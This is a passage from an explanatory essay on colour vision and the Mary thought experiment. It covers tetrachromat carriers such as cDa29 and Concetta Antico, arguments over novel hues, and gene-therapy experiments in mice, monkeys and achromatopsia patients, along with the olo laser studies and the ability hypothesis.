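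Separating the discs does not require a fourth dimension. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, had already shown that men with an altered M cone, who have only three cone types, can see some colour differences that people with ordinary vision miss, though they miss others. cDa29 could make both the distinctions her colour-deficient sons made and those made by her third son, who has normal vision. Nine carriers took the disc test, and three besides cDa29 showed signs of the extra dimension. But all three made errors in the flash test near a particular ratio, as trichromats do.

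cDa29's genes help to explain her result. By one set of laboratory measurements, her three longer-wave pigments peak at about 530, 545 and 557 nm, which leaves a wide gap of 12 nm between the altered pigment and the L pigment. But another carrier had a gap of 11 nm and did nothing unusual, while a third had a gap of only 4 nm and showed signs of the extra dimension on the disc test. The researchers suggest that the numbers of each type of cone, and the density of pigment inside them, also matter. They doubt that well-spaced pigments are enough to produce strong tetrachromacy.

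The evidence that cDa29 uses a fourth cone is still very good. The flash test covers only a part of the spectrum where S cones barely respond, and it shows that her colour vision has three dimensions there instead of two. If her S cones add another dimension, as they do in other people, she has four. Nobody has confirmed this by having her match lights from the whole spectrum with four lamps. Because the researchers chose the mothers they thought most promising, one in 24 is a poor estimate of how common such women are.

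Jordan and Mollon (2019) noted in *Tetrachromacy* that public interest in the condition had grown while rigorous studies remained rare. The philosopher Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, reports their estimate that 48,585 people in the United Kingdom have a fourth type of cone with the best spacing. They expect only a few of these people to see as cDa29 does. Researchers must test each candidate in person with special lamps because computer screens make every colour from three lights. When Newall wrote, nobody had found a second person with cDa29's abilities.

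### A painter who sees hundreds of greys

The best-known potential tetrachromat is the Australian painter Concetta Antico. In *The Veridicality of Color* (2015), Kimberly Jameson, Winkler and colleagues compared her with a painter who has three cone types (a trichromat), a trichromat who does not paint, and a woman who has genes for four cone types but is not an artist. Newall reports that Antico did best. She was more sensitive to small differences in a range of colours, especially reddish ones, and saw richer colours in dim light. The researchers think her genes and her training both contributed.

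With only three people for comparison, the study cannot determine how much each contributed. Greater sensitivity also does not establish a fourth dimension of colour vision, since Konstantakopoulou and colleagues found that carriers could have an advantage in dim light that pooled signals would explain. No published result shows that Antico rejected every possible match, as cDa29 did. Jameson's group calls her a "potential tetrachromat", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

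The doctor in northern England known as cDa29 has stayed anonymous, but Antico has talked about her colours at length. Antico says she sees lilacs, lavenders, violets and emeralds where other people see grey. The writer Maureen Seaberg, who also has genes for four cone types, says she can see forty shades of green in a single blade of grass. Antico and Seaberg both use ordinary colour words and seem content with them. Antico also says that her painting students come to see what she sees if they look closely enough. If so, seeing those colours cannot require a fourth cone, and her students, like Mary, would need only to look.

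Jordan and Mollon pointed out in their 2019 review that a tetrachromat cannot show trichromats her extra colours by painting them accurately. If she matched every paint to her subject perfectly, the picture would look like an ordinary realistic painting to everyone else. Antico says she paints exactly what she sees, but accurate matching cannot explain the unexpected streaks of lilac and green in her landscapes. Newall notes that Impressionists with no known fourth cone painted shadows blue and mixed complementary colours into their surfaces. Jameson's group suggests that Antico exaggerates differences that other people cannot see, to make them visible. If so, we cannot tell from her paintings what the original colours were.

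### Newall's case for a new hue

The philosopher C. L. Hardin had imagined a "visual superwoman" who sees a third pair of opposing hues and pities everyone else. In 2014 he asked whether cDa29 was such a woman and answered "Probably not", though he regretted that nobody had asked her about the quality of her experience. Seeing finer shades of familiar colours would explain her success as well as seeing new hues would.

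Newall disagrees, arguing that cDa29's results already show that she sees at least one novel hue, and that other functional tetrachromats probably do too. He begins with the matching test, in which cDa29 accepted no mixture of red and green light as a match for pure orange light. As the proportion of green rises, the mixture changes smoothly from red through orange and yellow to green, so every orange between red and yellow appears somewhere in the series. If the pure light looked to cDa29 like any of these oranges, one of the mixtures would match it. None did, so Newall concludes that the light must look to her like something outside the series.

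Newall explains where such a colour could fit by considering how red and green must seem to someone who is red–green colour-blind. On the usual account, this person sees a spectrum of yellow, grey and blue, which has no gap for red or green, just as ours has no gap for a new hue. For other people, red and green lie over that spectrum, so that parts of the yellow become orange or lime and parts of the blue become violet or turquoise. Newall thinks a new hue lies over our spectrum in the same way, and that cDa29 sees it where we see only orange. She might see it only as a tint in other colours, or also on its own.

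Newall adds that cDa29's quick answers suggest the difference was obvious to her, as differences between hues are, and not one she had to search for. He also argues that a fourth cone helps only if its signal stays separate from the others, which requires a new opponent channel. Since he takes each of our two colour channels to carry a pair of elementary hues, he expects a new channel to carry a new pair. He knows of no physiological model that would give a tetrachromat only finer shades, because a woman whose fourth signal merged with another would accept the ordinary colour matches.

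Newall also discusses the 1993 participants' complaints about the wrong kind of orange. One participant said she wanted to add more orange to the mixture, not more red. This makes little sense to a trichromat, who would add red to make yellow more orange. Newall doubts that several adult women misunderstood basic colour words. He suggests that they used "orange" for a hue that the mixture lacked and other people cannot see. He also cites Antico, who says that red shoes often do not match a red dress, and Seaberg, who says that clothes that look matched to other people can clash horribly. Newall thinks that slightly different shades would look awkward together but would not clash so badly.

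### Is there a gap after all?

The series of mixtures contains every hue between red and green, but it leaves out many familiar colours, including pink, peach and brown. Colours differ in saturation and brightness as well as in hue. The pure light might look a vivid orange to cDa29, while even the closest mixture looks a paler orange. Changing the ratio of red to green, or the brightness of either light, would not remove the difference. She would then tell the lights apart every time using two colours that any trichromat can see.

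The women's descriptions suggest something like this. One said that the mixture began to look pink when she added more red. Another said that it went from too green to pink without becoming orange. Pink is a pale red, familiar to everyone with normal vision. Newall infers that the second woman may have seen no orange or yellow in the series. But his main argument depends on the series containing every orange. If a tetrachromat saw the mixtures change from green to red through pale colours, ordinary orange would be missing from the series, and the pure light could look ordinary orange to her.

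There is also reason to doubt that these women were functional tetrachromats. Three of the four whom Jordan and Mollon quoted carried an altered L cone, and every carrier of that kind accepted an ordinary range of matches in the two-mixture test. No one gave these women a test like cDa29's, in which she had to pick out the mixture without knowing where it was.

The complaints about clothes are even weaker evidence of tetrachromacy. People with only three cone types can see differences between dyes that others miss if their cones have slightly unusual sensitivities, as some men's do because of an altered M cone. How badly two reds clash also depends on taste, and a painter may have stronger feelings about it than most people.

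Newall has a good answer to the objection that Antico and Seaberg describe their experience in ordinary words. Children learn "orange" by looking at oranges, carrots and paint. A girl who saw a new hue in all of these would learn to call it orange, and nobody would have reason to correct her. She might never find out that other people did not see it. Jordan says that cDa29 had no idea her vision was unusual. So the women's vocabulary is at most weak evidence against novel hues, and it is not evidence for them either if women with and without a new hue would use the same words. Unlike Fred, no woman in these studies has invented names for new colours.

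The appeal to physiology rests on the assumption that a new channel brings new hues. Newall accepts that the early opponent channels do not match the elementary hues, but replies that they still determine which elements colour experience has. It is hard to see how he can be confident of this when nobody knows how the brain gets from those channels to the elementary hues.

### An extra band in the rainbow?

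If Newall is right, cDa29 should see at least one extra band in a rainbow. A participant in the 1993 study, whom journalists called Mrs M, says she sees ten bands. But a rainbow spreads light out by wavelength, and a fourth human cone should help little in telling wavelengths apart. *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance*, the 2016 model mentioned earlier, predicts almost no improvement for an eye like cDa29's.

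The model calculates the smallest change of wavelength that any brain could reliably detect from the light its cones absorb. The number of photons that a cone absorbs varies at random, so a small change of wavelength can disappear in the noise. For light of intensity I and wavelength λ, the limit is

Δλ = 1/√J(λ), where J(λ) = I Σ qᵢ′(λ)²/qᵢ(λ).

Here qᵢ is the probability that cones of type i absorb a photon, and qᵢ′ is its rate of change with wavelength. Each cone type adds a term to the sum, and contributes most where its sensitivity changes steeply, because a small change in wavelength then changes its signal a lot. But a fourth type also takes up retinal space that other cones would have filled, which shrinks their terms. In the model, cDa29's extra cone peaks at 555 nm, between M and L, so its signal mostly duplicates theirs. For a finch, whose four cone types are spread evenly from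 ultraviolet to red, the same calculation predicts accurate discrimination well into the ultraviolet.

This does not refute Newall, since a new hue could change how the rainbow divides into bands without letting anyone distinguish more wavelengths. Trichromats see the spectrum in bands although they can distinguish many wavelengths within each one. But the new hue would have to appear and fade gradually, because sharp edges would require cDa29 to notice changes of wavelength that her cones cannot reliably signal. The prediction also fits her test results, because in the flash test she had to tell a pure light from a mixture, not from another pure light. The model's creators add that a tetrachromat may see many mixtures that have no place in a trichromat's colour space.

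### What follows from a fourth dimension

There is a better argument than Newall's that a true tetrachromat must see some colours we don't know. It covers saturation and brightness as well as hue. Suppose a woman's four cone signals can vary independently and she can see the difference whichever way they vary. Suppose also that lights that affect her cones similarly look similar to her. Then her colours cannot all fit into the three-dimensional space of ordinary colours.

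A simpler case shows why. If you walk once round a circular track while a single number records your position and changes smoothly, the number must return to its starting value at the end of the lap. It therefore rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, and passes through the values in between at least twice, so two different places on the track have the same number. This means a loop cannot fit into a line, and neither can a flat surface, because it contains loops.

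The same happens when four dimensions are mapped to three. Suppose each light that differs from a grey light by a fixed amount, in any combination of the four cone signals, is given a colour from the ordinary space, so that similar lights get similar colours. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that some pair of lights on opposite sides of the grey will get the same colour. The woman could not tell these two lights apart by their colour, which contradicts the assumption that she can.

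Real people can distinguish only a finite number of lights, and any finite number of lights could each have a different place in ordinary colour space. But fitting them all in without overlap would mean giving very different colours to some lights that hardly differ. Vision does not seem to work like that, and cDa29 said the test field looked smooth.

The evidence has a more serious gap. The flash test used a pure light at various brightnesses and a series of mixtures. Each set forms a line, and two lines in a three-dimensional space can easily miss each other, so cDa29's perfect score does not by itself require any colour outside ordinary colour space. To apply the theorem to her, we must assume that she would do as well with lights that vary in every direction, including those that affect her S cones. This is a reasonable guess from what researchers know about her, but they have not tested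 it.

If she would, her experience would have a dimension that ours lacks, and extra shades between the colours we already see could not account for it. But the argument does not show that the new dimension is one of hue. Brightness is also a dimension of colour, and two greys can differ in brightness without differing in hue. cDa29's oranges might likewise differ from each other in some further way that is as unlike hue as brightness is, and topology cannot rule this out. Seaberg's countless greens do not settle the matter either. Newall calculates that ten visible degrees of a novel hue would multiply the number of greens by ten, but ten degrees of any new quality would do the same.

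Comparison with other forms of colour vision also supports Newall. People without colour vision see only light and dark. On the usual account, dichromats also see blue and yellow, and trichromats see red and green too. Each added comparison between cones has come with a new pair of hues, so it is sensible to guess that cDa29 sees another pair. But the guess rests on only two cases, and philosophers disagree about what dichromats see.

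### Could she see more exact versions of our colours?

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert propose that dichromats see colours that are less determinate than ours, where a determinate colour is a more specific version of a general one, as scarlet is of red. They reject the usual account, on which red–green dichromats see only pure blues and yellows. As Macpherson explains, they begin by pointing out that this account implies that these dichromats see nearly everything in the wrong colour, since few things are purely blue or yellow.

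They argue that a trichromat needs two signals to see pure yellow. One channel signals yellow, and the other signals that red and green are in balance. Dichromats lack the second channel, and a missing channel does not signal balance. They therefore see only that a thing is yellowish, which is true of lemons, limes and oranges alike. Dichromats see the colour of all three correctly, but less precisely than trichromats do.

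By the same reasoning, cDa29 would see colours more precisely than we do. Our pure yellow would be a general colour, and she would see several specific versions of it. None of her colours would be quite the same as any of ours, but both she and we would usually be right about the colours of things.

This could be true even if she also sees new hues, as the dichromat's case shows, although Newall treats it as the view that she sees only finer shades. Orange and lime are both specific versions of yellowish, and they differ because one contains red and the other contains green, neither of which the dichromat has seen on this account. In the same way, two of cDa29's yellows could both be specific versions of our yellow and differ in a hue that we have never seen. Byrne and Hilbert's account therefore leaves open whether her yellows differ only in shade or also in a hue that is new to us.

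Their account also depends on the claim that dichromats lack a whole opponent channel, which Macpherson says no physiological evidence supports. People who are colour-blind in only one eye should be the best witnesses, because they can compare the two eyes, but their reports conflict. Some report only blue and yellow through the affected eye, while others also report some red or green. Byrne and Hilbert set this evidence aside because they think the good eye will have given such people the channel that other dichromats lack.

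Macpherson thinks cDa29 sees novel colours on either account, so she does not choose between them. She calls the reasons for believing in such colours "conclusive", and she may well be right on her broad definition, which includes more specific versions of familiar colours. She also considers whether the extra quality might not be a colour at all, but she would not hesitate to call it one if it covered surfaces evenly and could vary in lightness and saturation. However, a quality could meet these conditions without being an elementary hue, which the Fred example requires.

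Asking cDa29 how the lights look to her could do more to settle this than testing again whether she can tell them apart. Researchers could show her the pure 590 nm light beside the closest mixture she can make and ask whether one just looks paler. If she said no, they could ask how the difference compares in size with that between red and yellow, or between two neighbouring shades of orange. She could answer both questions without having a name for a new hue.

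## What happened when experiments extended colour vision?

cDa29 has had her fourth cone type since birth, so she cannot say what it added. An experiment that gives someone a new working receptor, or drives the existing receptors in a new way, allows a comparison between before and after. The earliest subjects were animals, which can show that they tell two lights apart but not how either light looks to them.

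### Mice with a human pigment

Mice normally have two cone pigments and, according to UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors*, see colours much as some red–green colour-blind people do. In *Emergence of novel color vision in mice*, Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2007) used mice to re-create a step in our evolution in which a change to a pigment gene on the X chromosome gave an ancestor of today's primates a third type of cone. Nobody knew whether the new cone would have improved that animal's vision at once, or only after the brain had evolved over many generations to use it.

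The geneticist Jeremy Nathans and his group bred mice with the human L pigment gene in place of the gene for the mouse's own medium-wavelength pigment. A female with the mouse gene on one X chromosome and the human gene on the other has a retina with a patchwork of cones containing different pigments, as in women with four cone types. Males have only one X chromosome and cannot have both genes, so the experiment used only females, as Scientific American's *Now You See It* explains.

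The researchers trained the mice to pick the odd one out of three coloured panels. Review of Optometry reports that mice with the added pigment chose correctly 80% of the time, while unaltered mice did so a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In Phillips's *New clues to why we see red*, the vision scientist Jay Neitz says that a primate would have done better, partly because primates have more densely packed cones and many more of the cells that carry signals out of the retina.

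The mice could clearly use the new pigment without any evolution of the brain, but they might not have used it to see colour. Benson, Manning and Brainard (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, caution that better discrimination need not add a dimension to an animal's colour perception.

A mouse could choose the odd panel by its texture even if its brain treated all its longer-wave cones alike, as an ordinary mouse's brain does. A reddish light excites the cones with the human pigment more than their neighbours, so an evenly lit panel would look mottled to such a mouse. Another light might excite both kinds equally and look smooth. Jordan's team had the same worry about cDa29, but they could ask her whether the field looked patchy.

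### Dalton and Sam

The mice had grown up with their extra pigment. Neitz, Katherine Mancuso and their collaborators wanted to know whether an animal could use a pigment added in adulthood. In 2009 they reported injecting a virus carrying the human L pigment gene into the eyes of Dalton and Sam, two adult male squirrel monkeys that had been red–green colour-blind since birth. Some of the monkeys' cones began to make the new pigment.

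Neitz said in Science News' *Monkeys get full color vision* that the experiment was not supposed to work. People born with cataracts remain almost blind if surgeons remove the cataracts too late, because their brains never developed the connections needed to interpret signals from the eyes. Colour vision also seemed likely to depend on connections formed early in life.

The monkeys took a computerised test for colour blindness and got a drop of grape juice for each right answer. The testing lasted more than a year and a half and, according to Review of Optometry, covered 16 colours at 11 intensities each. Live Science's *Therapy Fixes Color Blindness in Monkeys* reports that five months after the injections, both animals could see red as if they had always been able to. According to Science News, they passed the tests as soon as their eyes made the pigment, so they apparently did not need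 long practice with the new signals.

News reports such as National Geographic's *Gene therapy gives full colour vision to colour-blind monkeys* described this as full colour vision. However, ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* reports that the monkeys, which had previously found only red discs against grey, learned to find green ones too, and notes that this does not prove they could tell red from green.

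The distinction matters because only some of the monkeys' cones gained the new pigment. A red patch would excite those cones more than their neighbours and a green patch would excite them less, so either patch might look mottled beside a grey one. A monkey could use this mottling to find both patches and still confuse them with each other. To tell them apart reliably, its brain would need to keep track of which cones had changed.

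If the monkeys did gain a third dimension of colour, they may have seen red and green for the first time. Alternatively, the new signals may have travelled along circuits that had always carried blue and yellow, so that things that used to look alike now looked slightly bluer or yellower. The speed of the change gives some support to this second idea, since the brain had little time to build anything new. The monkeys would have made the same choices in either case, so their choices alone can't show which happened.

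Dalton and Sam, unlike Fred, could not describe what they saw. A person given the same treatment could, but *Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review of colour-vision deficiency, found that red–green colour blindness in humans still had no effective treatment.

### People whose cones began to work

Doctors have treated people with achromatopsia, a rarer and more severe condition in which none of the cones work. It affects about one person in 30,000. These people see only with their rods, so the world looks grey to them and daylight is glaring. Most have a fault in one of two genes, CNGA3 or CNGB3, that cones need to respond to light. Since the cones are present, a virus that delivers a working copy of the gene might make them respond. The patient would then be much like the version of Mary who gains colour vision through a medical procedure, except that no patient knows every physical fact about colour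 vision.

The results so far have been modest. Fischer and colleagues (2020) treated nine people with a faulty CNGA3 gene and reported some improvement in their vision (*Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors*). Another trial treated 23 people with a faulty CNGB3 gene. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a 2024 review, lists a positive result for colour vision in six of them, but only one reported being better at telling colours apart. A 2025 review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, concludes that this trial showed no consistent sign of benefit.

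But standard tests may miss small changes. The neuroscientist Ayelet McKyton told DeMarco, in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, about a patient whose vision had not seemed to improve. Some months after treatment, the woman sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers. She said it looked as if it were glowing, and asked what colour it was.

McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, based their tests on such reports. Their four participants, three adults and a seven-year-old, had each received a working CNGA3 gene in one eye, so the untreated eye served as a comparison. None had described a dramatic change, but all said red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before.

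One test measured how light or dark each colour looked. Rods barely respond to red light, so people with achromatopsia usually see red as almost black. For the three adults, colours looked about as light through the treated eye as through the untreated one, and about as light as expected for someone who sees only with rods. This suggests that the treatment had not simply made red brighter for them. The child did see red as lighter than before.

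In another test, participants had to find a red stripe among grey stripes of various intensities. All four could find it only with the treated eye. When the researchers tried other colours, one participant could also find yellow, and another could find both yellow and cyan.

The last test was to find a red circle among grey ones. For people with ordinary colour vision, the red circle stands out immediately, however many grey ones surround it. The patients had to search, and they took longer as the number of circles grew. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the tests took place one to three years after treatment, so the patients had had plenty of time to adjust.

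When the researchers asked the adults what red looked like through the treated eye, the adults often said that they "had no appropriate words to describe it", as ScienceAlert quotes the paper. When pressed, they said that it glowed differently, shone, or seemed to lie on a different plane from the background. One told McKyton that it was "like a different dimension".

In the lightness test, red looked about as dark to the adults as ever, so they seem to have used words for brightness and depth, such as "glowing", to describe something that was neither. We would expect people to talk this way about a quality they had no words for, but they might also talk this way about a faint flicker or shimmer from cones that had only half recovered.

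The woman with the bedspread was in a similar position to Marianna, who sees colours before she learns which is which. The woman had heard the word "red" all her life and could now see something special about the flowers, but she had to ask what the colour was called. The answer did not tell her whether red looks the same to other people. Marianna could assume that her visual system was like other people's, but this woman had good reason to think that hers was not.

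McKyton does not claim that the patients can tell one colour from another. The tests only required them to distinguish a colour from grey, so red and yellow might have had the same glow. She hopes to scan patients while they see the glow, to find out whether it activates the brain areas that normally respond to colour. Those areas may never have developed, or may have taken on other functions. DeMarco reports that Michael Hoffmann's group scanned 17 people with achromatopsia and 19 without it, and looked at the part of the visual cortex that normally serves the centre of gaze. It was inactive in the people with achromatopsia, as it is in people born blind.

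If the brain is part of the problem, treatment should work better in younger patients. The child in McKyton's study did improve more than the adults, but one child is not much evidence. Pharmacy Times' *Gene therapy restores some vision in colorblind children* describes a London study in which researchers treated one eye in each of four patients aged 10 to 15. They then tested the patients with pairs of lights that change the signal from cones but not the signal from rods. The lights produced a brain response in two of the patients.

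Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, extended this work to seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16. Most gained cone signals in the visual cortex, and all who did could detect patterns they could not see before. The team gave two patients a full set of colour tests, including matching a yellow light with a mixture of red and green. The two recovered different abilities and had different experiences. People who receive much the same treatment may therefore not end up seeing the same thing, whereas Jackson's story assumes that people given Fred's visual system by surgeons would see what he sees.

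### A simulated brain that learns colour

It is not obvious how any brain could learn to use a new type of cone, because the signals it receives are not labelled by cone type and it is not given the number of types. In *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, Kotani and Ng (2024) built a computer model in which a simulated brain infers both from the signals alone.

The model has a simulated eye that looks at natural images and drifts slightly, as real eyes do even when we stare at one spot. The simulated brain receives the optic nerve signals O(t) at one moment and tries to predict the signals that will arrive a moment later:

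Ô(t+dt) = Ψ(Ω(Φ(O(t))))

Reading from the inside out, Φ converts the signals into an internal image of the scene, Ω shifts that image to allow for the eye's movement, and Ψ converts the shifted image back into the signals that the eye should now send. The brain then compares its prediction with what actually arrives:

E = ‖O(t+dt) − Ô(t+dt)‖²

To reduce this error E, it gradually adjusts its estimates of where each cone is, what type it is, and how strongly its neighbours inhibit it.

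Colour emerges because the brain needs it to predict cone signals well. Suppose an M cone receives light from a patch of a tomato, and then the eye drifts so that an L cone receives light from the same patch. The M cone's signal is not enough to predict the L cone's signal, because many different lights would have affected the M cone equally. The brain has to use nearby cones to estimate how the patch would affect both types, and it must know which cones are which. It needs one number per cone type for every point in the scene, so an eye with four types requires four numbers per point.

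Kotani and Ng gave the model a long list of numbers for each point, and it had to learn how many of them needed to vary independently. They then tested its colour vision as one would test a person's, by finding the smallest number of coloured lights that could be mixed to match any other light. Models with one to four types of cone needed as many lights as they had cone types. In a model with three cone types, colour vision started with one dimension, gained a second after about 1,200 steps of learning, and gained a third much later. When Kotani and Ng removed the learning, it stayed at one dimension.

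They also simulated the treatment given to the monkeys Dalton and Sam. They trained a model with only S and M cones, then gave some of its M cones the L pigment. Right after the change, the model still had the colour vision of a dichromat. It gained a third dimension of colour vision only after further learning. This happened even when the treated cones held a mixture of both pigments, as the monkeys' did.

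Kotani and Ng consider this consistent with the monkey experiment, but the two are in some tension. Science News reports that the monkeys succeeded as soon as their eyes made the pigment, whereas the simulated brain had to learn first. The pigment may have built up slowly enough for the monkeys to learn along the way. Or they may have first used something simpler, such as texture, which would not require their brains to sort the cones by type. Testing which colours the monkeys could tell apart in the first days might have distinguished these explanations.

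When Kotani and Ng added a fourth cone type to a trained three-cone model, the model developed four-dimensional colour vision, which suggests that an added cone could do the same for people. The paper's main text puts the new cone's peak sensitivity between those of S and M, but a figure caption puts it between those of M and L. This matters because a cone between S and M could add far more than one between M and L, where women like cDa29 have their fourth cone.

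Wachtler and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion with an earlier model, but Kotani and Ng's model also uses information from eye movements, which carry each patch of a scene across many cones. Benson and colleagues found that even without such movements, a program could work out how many types of cone there were and sort individual cones by measuring how closely their signals rise and fall together. These models show that the signals can contain the information a brain needs, but not that real brains extract it this way. Kotani and Ng hope that others will replace their learning method with one closer to biology.

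Their work also illustrates how little we can learn about experience by counting dimensions of colour. To show what their models see, Kotani and Ng convert the internal image into an ordinary colour picture, using the conversion that comes closest to a normal photograph of the scene. The two-cone models produce pictures in blues and yellows, and the three-cone model produces one in full colour. There is no picture for the four-cone model, because a screen can show only three dimensions of colour. The other pictures don't really show the view from inside a model either, since a different conversion would have given the same internal image other colours.

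### Light that no cone should see

Ren Ng's laboratory at Berkeley has also tried to extend people's colour vision without adding a receptor. It used an instrument that corrects for the blur caused by the eye's optics and can focus a laser on single cones.

*Decoupling Retinal Input from its Physiological Constraints* (Doyle, 2026) reports a set of experiments that extended the range of wavelengths people could see. Infrared light is normally almost invisible because each photon has too little energy to trigger a cone. But if two photons arrive together, their combined energy can equal that of one photon of half the wavelength. Tightly focusing infrared light at 1,064 nm made it look about 25 times brighter to five people. They could match it with a mixture of ordinary green and red light, and on average it looked like light of about 550 nm, a yellowish green. Extending the visible range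 did not add any colours, as the principle of univariance would lead us to expect.

### Olo

To produce a new colour with existing cones, researchers have to make the cones respond in a combination that does not normally occur. One such combination is a response from the M cones alone. Ordinary light cannot produce it, because the M sensitivity curve lies between the L and S curves and overlaps both, so any light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones.

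Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce this combination by aiming light only at M cones. They named the resulting colour "olo". They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a small region of each person's retina. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's movements while a laser delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light per second to the M cones. The person looked at a fixed point and saw a coloured square off to one side, about as wide as a fingernail at arm's length.

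Nobody has seen olo in its ideal form, because the aim was far from perfect. The team estimated that only a third of the light captured by cones went to the intended cell, and the rest leaked into its neighbours. One participant's cones were 60% L, 32% M and 8% S. If the leaked light spread among them in those proportions, M cones captured about 55% of the total, compared with 32% from an unaimed beam.

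Five people with normal colour vision made 222 colour matches. Three were co-authors who knew the study's purpose but not which condition they were seeing. The other two worked in one of the laboratories but did not know the purpose. The laser square alternated with an adjustable square in the same place, and participants turned dials until the two looked the same. Every 30 seconds, multicoloured patterns replaced the display for 15 seconds to reduce afterimages.

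The most important matches used nearly pure wavelengths, which are the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce. Participants could not match olo with any of these until they added white light to olo. The diluted olo then matched a teal between 501 and 512 nm. Adding white moves a colour towards the middle of the colour space. Since the teal lies on the outer edge of the natural range, undiluted olo must lie outside that range.

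A control condition supports this conclusion. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers shifted each dose of light by two cones, so that it usually hit the wrong target, and the square took on the ordinary colour of the laser. The square was sometimes uneven, and the researchers told participants to match whichever part looked least like the laser. That instruction could have exaggerated the effect, but it produced no new colour when the light was shifted.

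The participants could also use these colours to recognise shapes. In one task, the laser drew a line by stimulating L cones, against a background made by stimulating M cones, and participants chose which of four directions the line pointed. In another, they said which way a dot was rotating. Each person completed 20 trials of each task with accurate aim and 20 with shifted aim. With accurate aim, they reported red or orange shapes on a green or blue-green background and usually answered correctly. With shifted aim, they saw a yellow-green square and could only guess.

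When the study appeared, the vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo was not a new colour but a more saturated green. The participants' descriptions support him. They called it "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue", and rated its saturation four out of four, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearly pure wavelengths of similar hue. The researchers also describe it as a blue-green of unprecedented saturation, and Doyle, who reports the experiment again in a 2026 dissertation, calls it a colour with a saturation beyond the natural range.

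So the two sides agree about what people saw and differ over whether to call it new. Olo was new in that no ordinary light can produce it, although people may have glimpsed something similar before. Staring at red light tires the L cones, and a green light then briefly looks more vivid than it otherwise could. Olo extends a familiar range of colours, as a vivid red would for someone who had seen only pinks. Three cone signals still determine how it looks, so it adds no dimension to colour space, and nobody reported an unfamiliar hue. It is therefore not the kind of colour that Fred is supposed to see. Fong and colleagues note, however, that adding white to a colour can change its hue slightly, so undiluted olo may not have exactly the same hue as the teal that matched it.

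### Reddish green

Other experiments have tried to produce a combination of hues that ordinary vision seems to rule out. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida showed people a red area beside a green one and used an eye tracker to move the image with the eye, so that the border stayed on the same part of the retina. A border held there fades from view because the signals from the retina stop changing. As it faded, the two colours ran together, and some people reported a colour that was red and green at once. Others, including an artist who knew a great many colour names, said they saw a colour but could not name it.

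Later results conflict. In 2001 Vincent Billock and colleagues obtained similar reports when they made the red and green equally bright. But in 2006 Po-Jang Hsieh and Peter Tse found that when the border between the colours faded, people saw ordinary intermediate colours, such as brown. The original evidence consists almost entirely of what people said they saw, whereas researchers checked olo with a matching test. If reddish green is real, no mixture of ordinary lights should match it.

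### An imitation fourth cone

Fong and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of the laser, as does Doyle: imitating a receptor that the person does not have. Researchers would give some of the person's cones whatever dose of light made them respond as if they contained a different pigment. The brain would then receive the signals of a retina with four types of cone, although the person had only three. In the earlier example with invented numbers, only the fourth cone distinguished a pure yellow from a mixture of red and green, by responding 7 to one and 6 to the other. The laser could produce both responses in a person with ordinary eyes.

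The obstacles are considerable because the square is small, the person has to keep looking at a fixed point, and so much light leaks between neighbouring cones that a difference between 7 and 6 might disappear. If Kotani and Ng are right that the brain has to learn how many types of cone it has, a few hours in the laboratory might also not be long enough. Patients with achromatopsia have had their new signals for years, and red still does not stand out for them.

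But Fong and colleagues point out that the method could explore how an added cone type changes the experience of colour, which the monkey experiment could not. The participants would be adults who already know what yellow looks like. The researchers could switch the imitation cone on and off within a minute and ask them whether the two lights now looked like two different yellows, or whether one of them looked like something else.

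## Does first sight of a colour bring an ability or an acquaintance rather than a fact?

Suppose a volunteer saw a new colour as soon as the imitation cone came on. She would know something she hadn't known a minute earlier, as Mary does when she sees her first tomato. Jackson needs this to be knowledge of a fact, since only a fact missing from Mary's complete physical knowledge would count against physicalism. But we also talk of knowing how to swim and of knowing Paris, and neither seems to be knowledge that something is true. The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that Mary gains an ability, like knowing how to swim, while Earl Conee thought she gains an acquaintance, which is more like knowing Paris.

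### The abilities Mary gains

Nemirow worked out his view in a 1979 dissertation, three years before Jackson introduced Mary. In its simplest form, the view is that knowing what an experience is like is just knowing how to imagine it. Lewis (1983) took up the idea in his postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, using the example of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. You can read all you like about Vegemite without finding out what it tastes like, and then find out from one mouthful.

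*What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) argues that tasting Vegemite gives you the abilities to remember the taste, imagine it, and recognise it if it comes again. You can also imagine related tastes, such as Vegemite ice cream, well enough to predict whether you would ask for a second helping. According to the ability hypothesis, knowing what Vegemite tastes like is just having these abilities. On this view, when Mary sees a tomato, she becomes able to remember, imagine and recognise red, but she learns no fact.

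If knowing what red looks like is an ability, it would be no surprise that Mary couldn't gain it from lectures. In a passage that Frankish (2005) reprints in *Consciousness*, Lewis points out that no amount of information will enable you to wiggle your ears if you can't already, or make you really good with chopsticks. Someone who memorises the exact shape of a C-38 locomotive may still not recognise one by sight, and someone who recognises it at once may be unable to describe its shape. Lewis admits that some abilities require only information, such as the ability to open a bank vault's combination lock, but he thinks that knowing what red looks like is not an ability of that kind.

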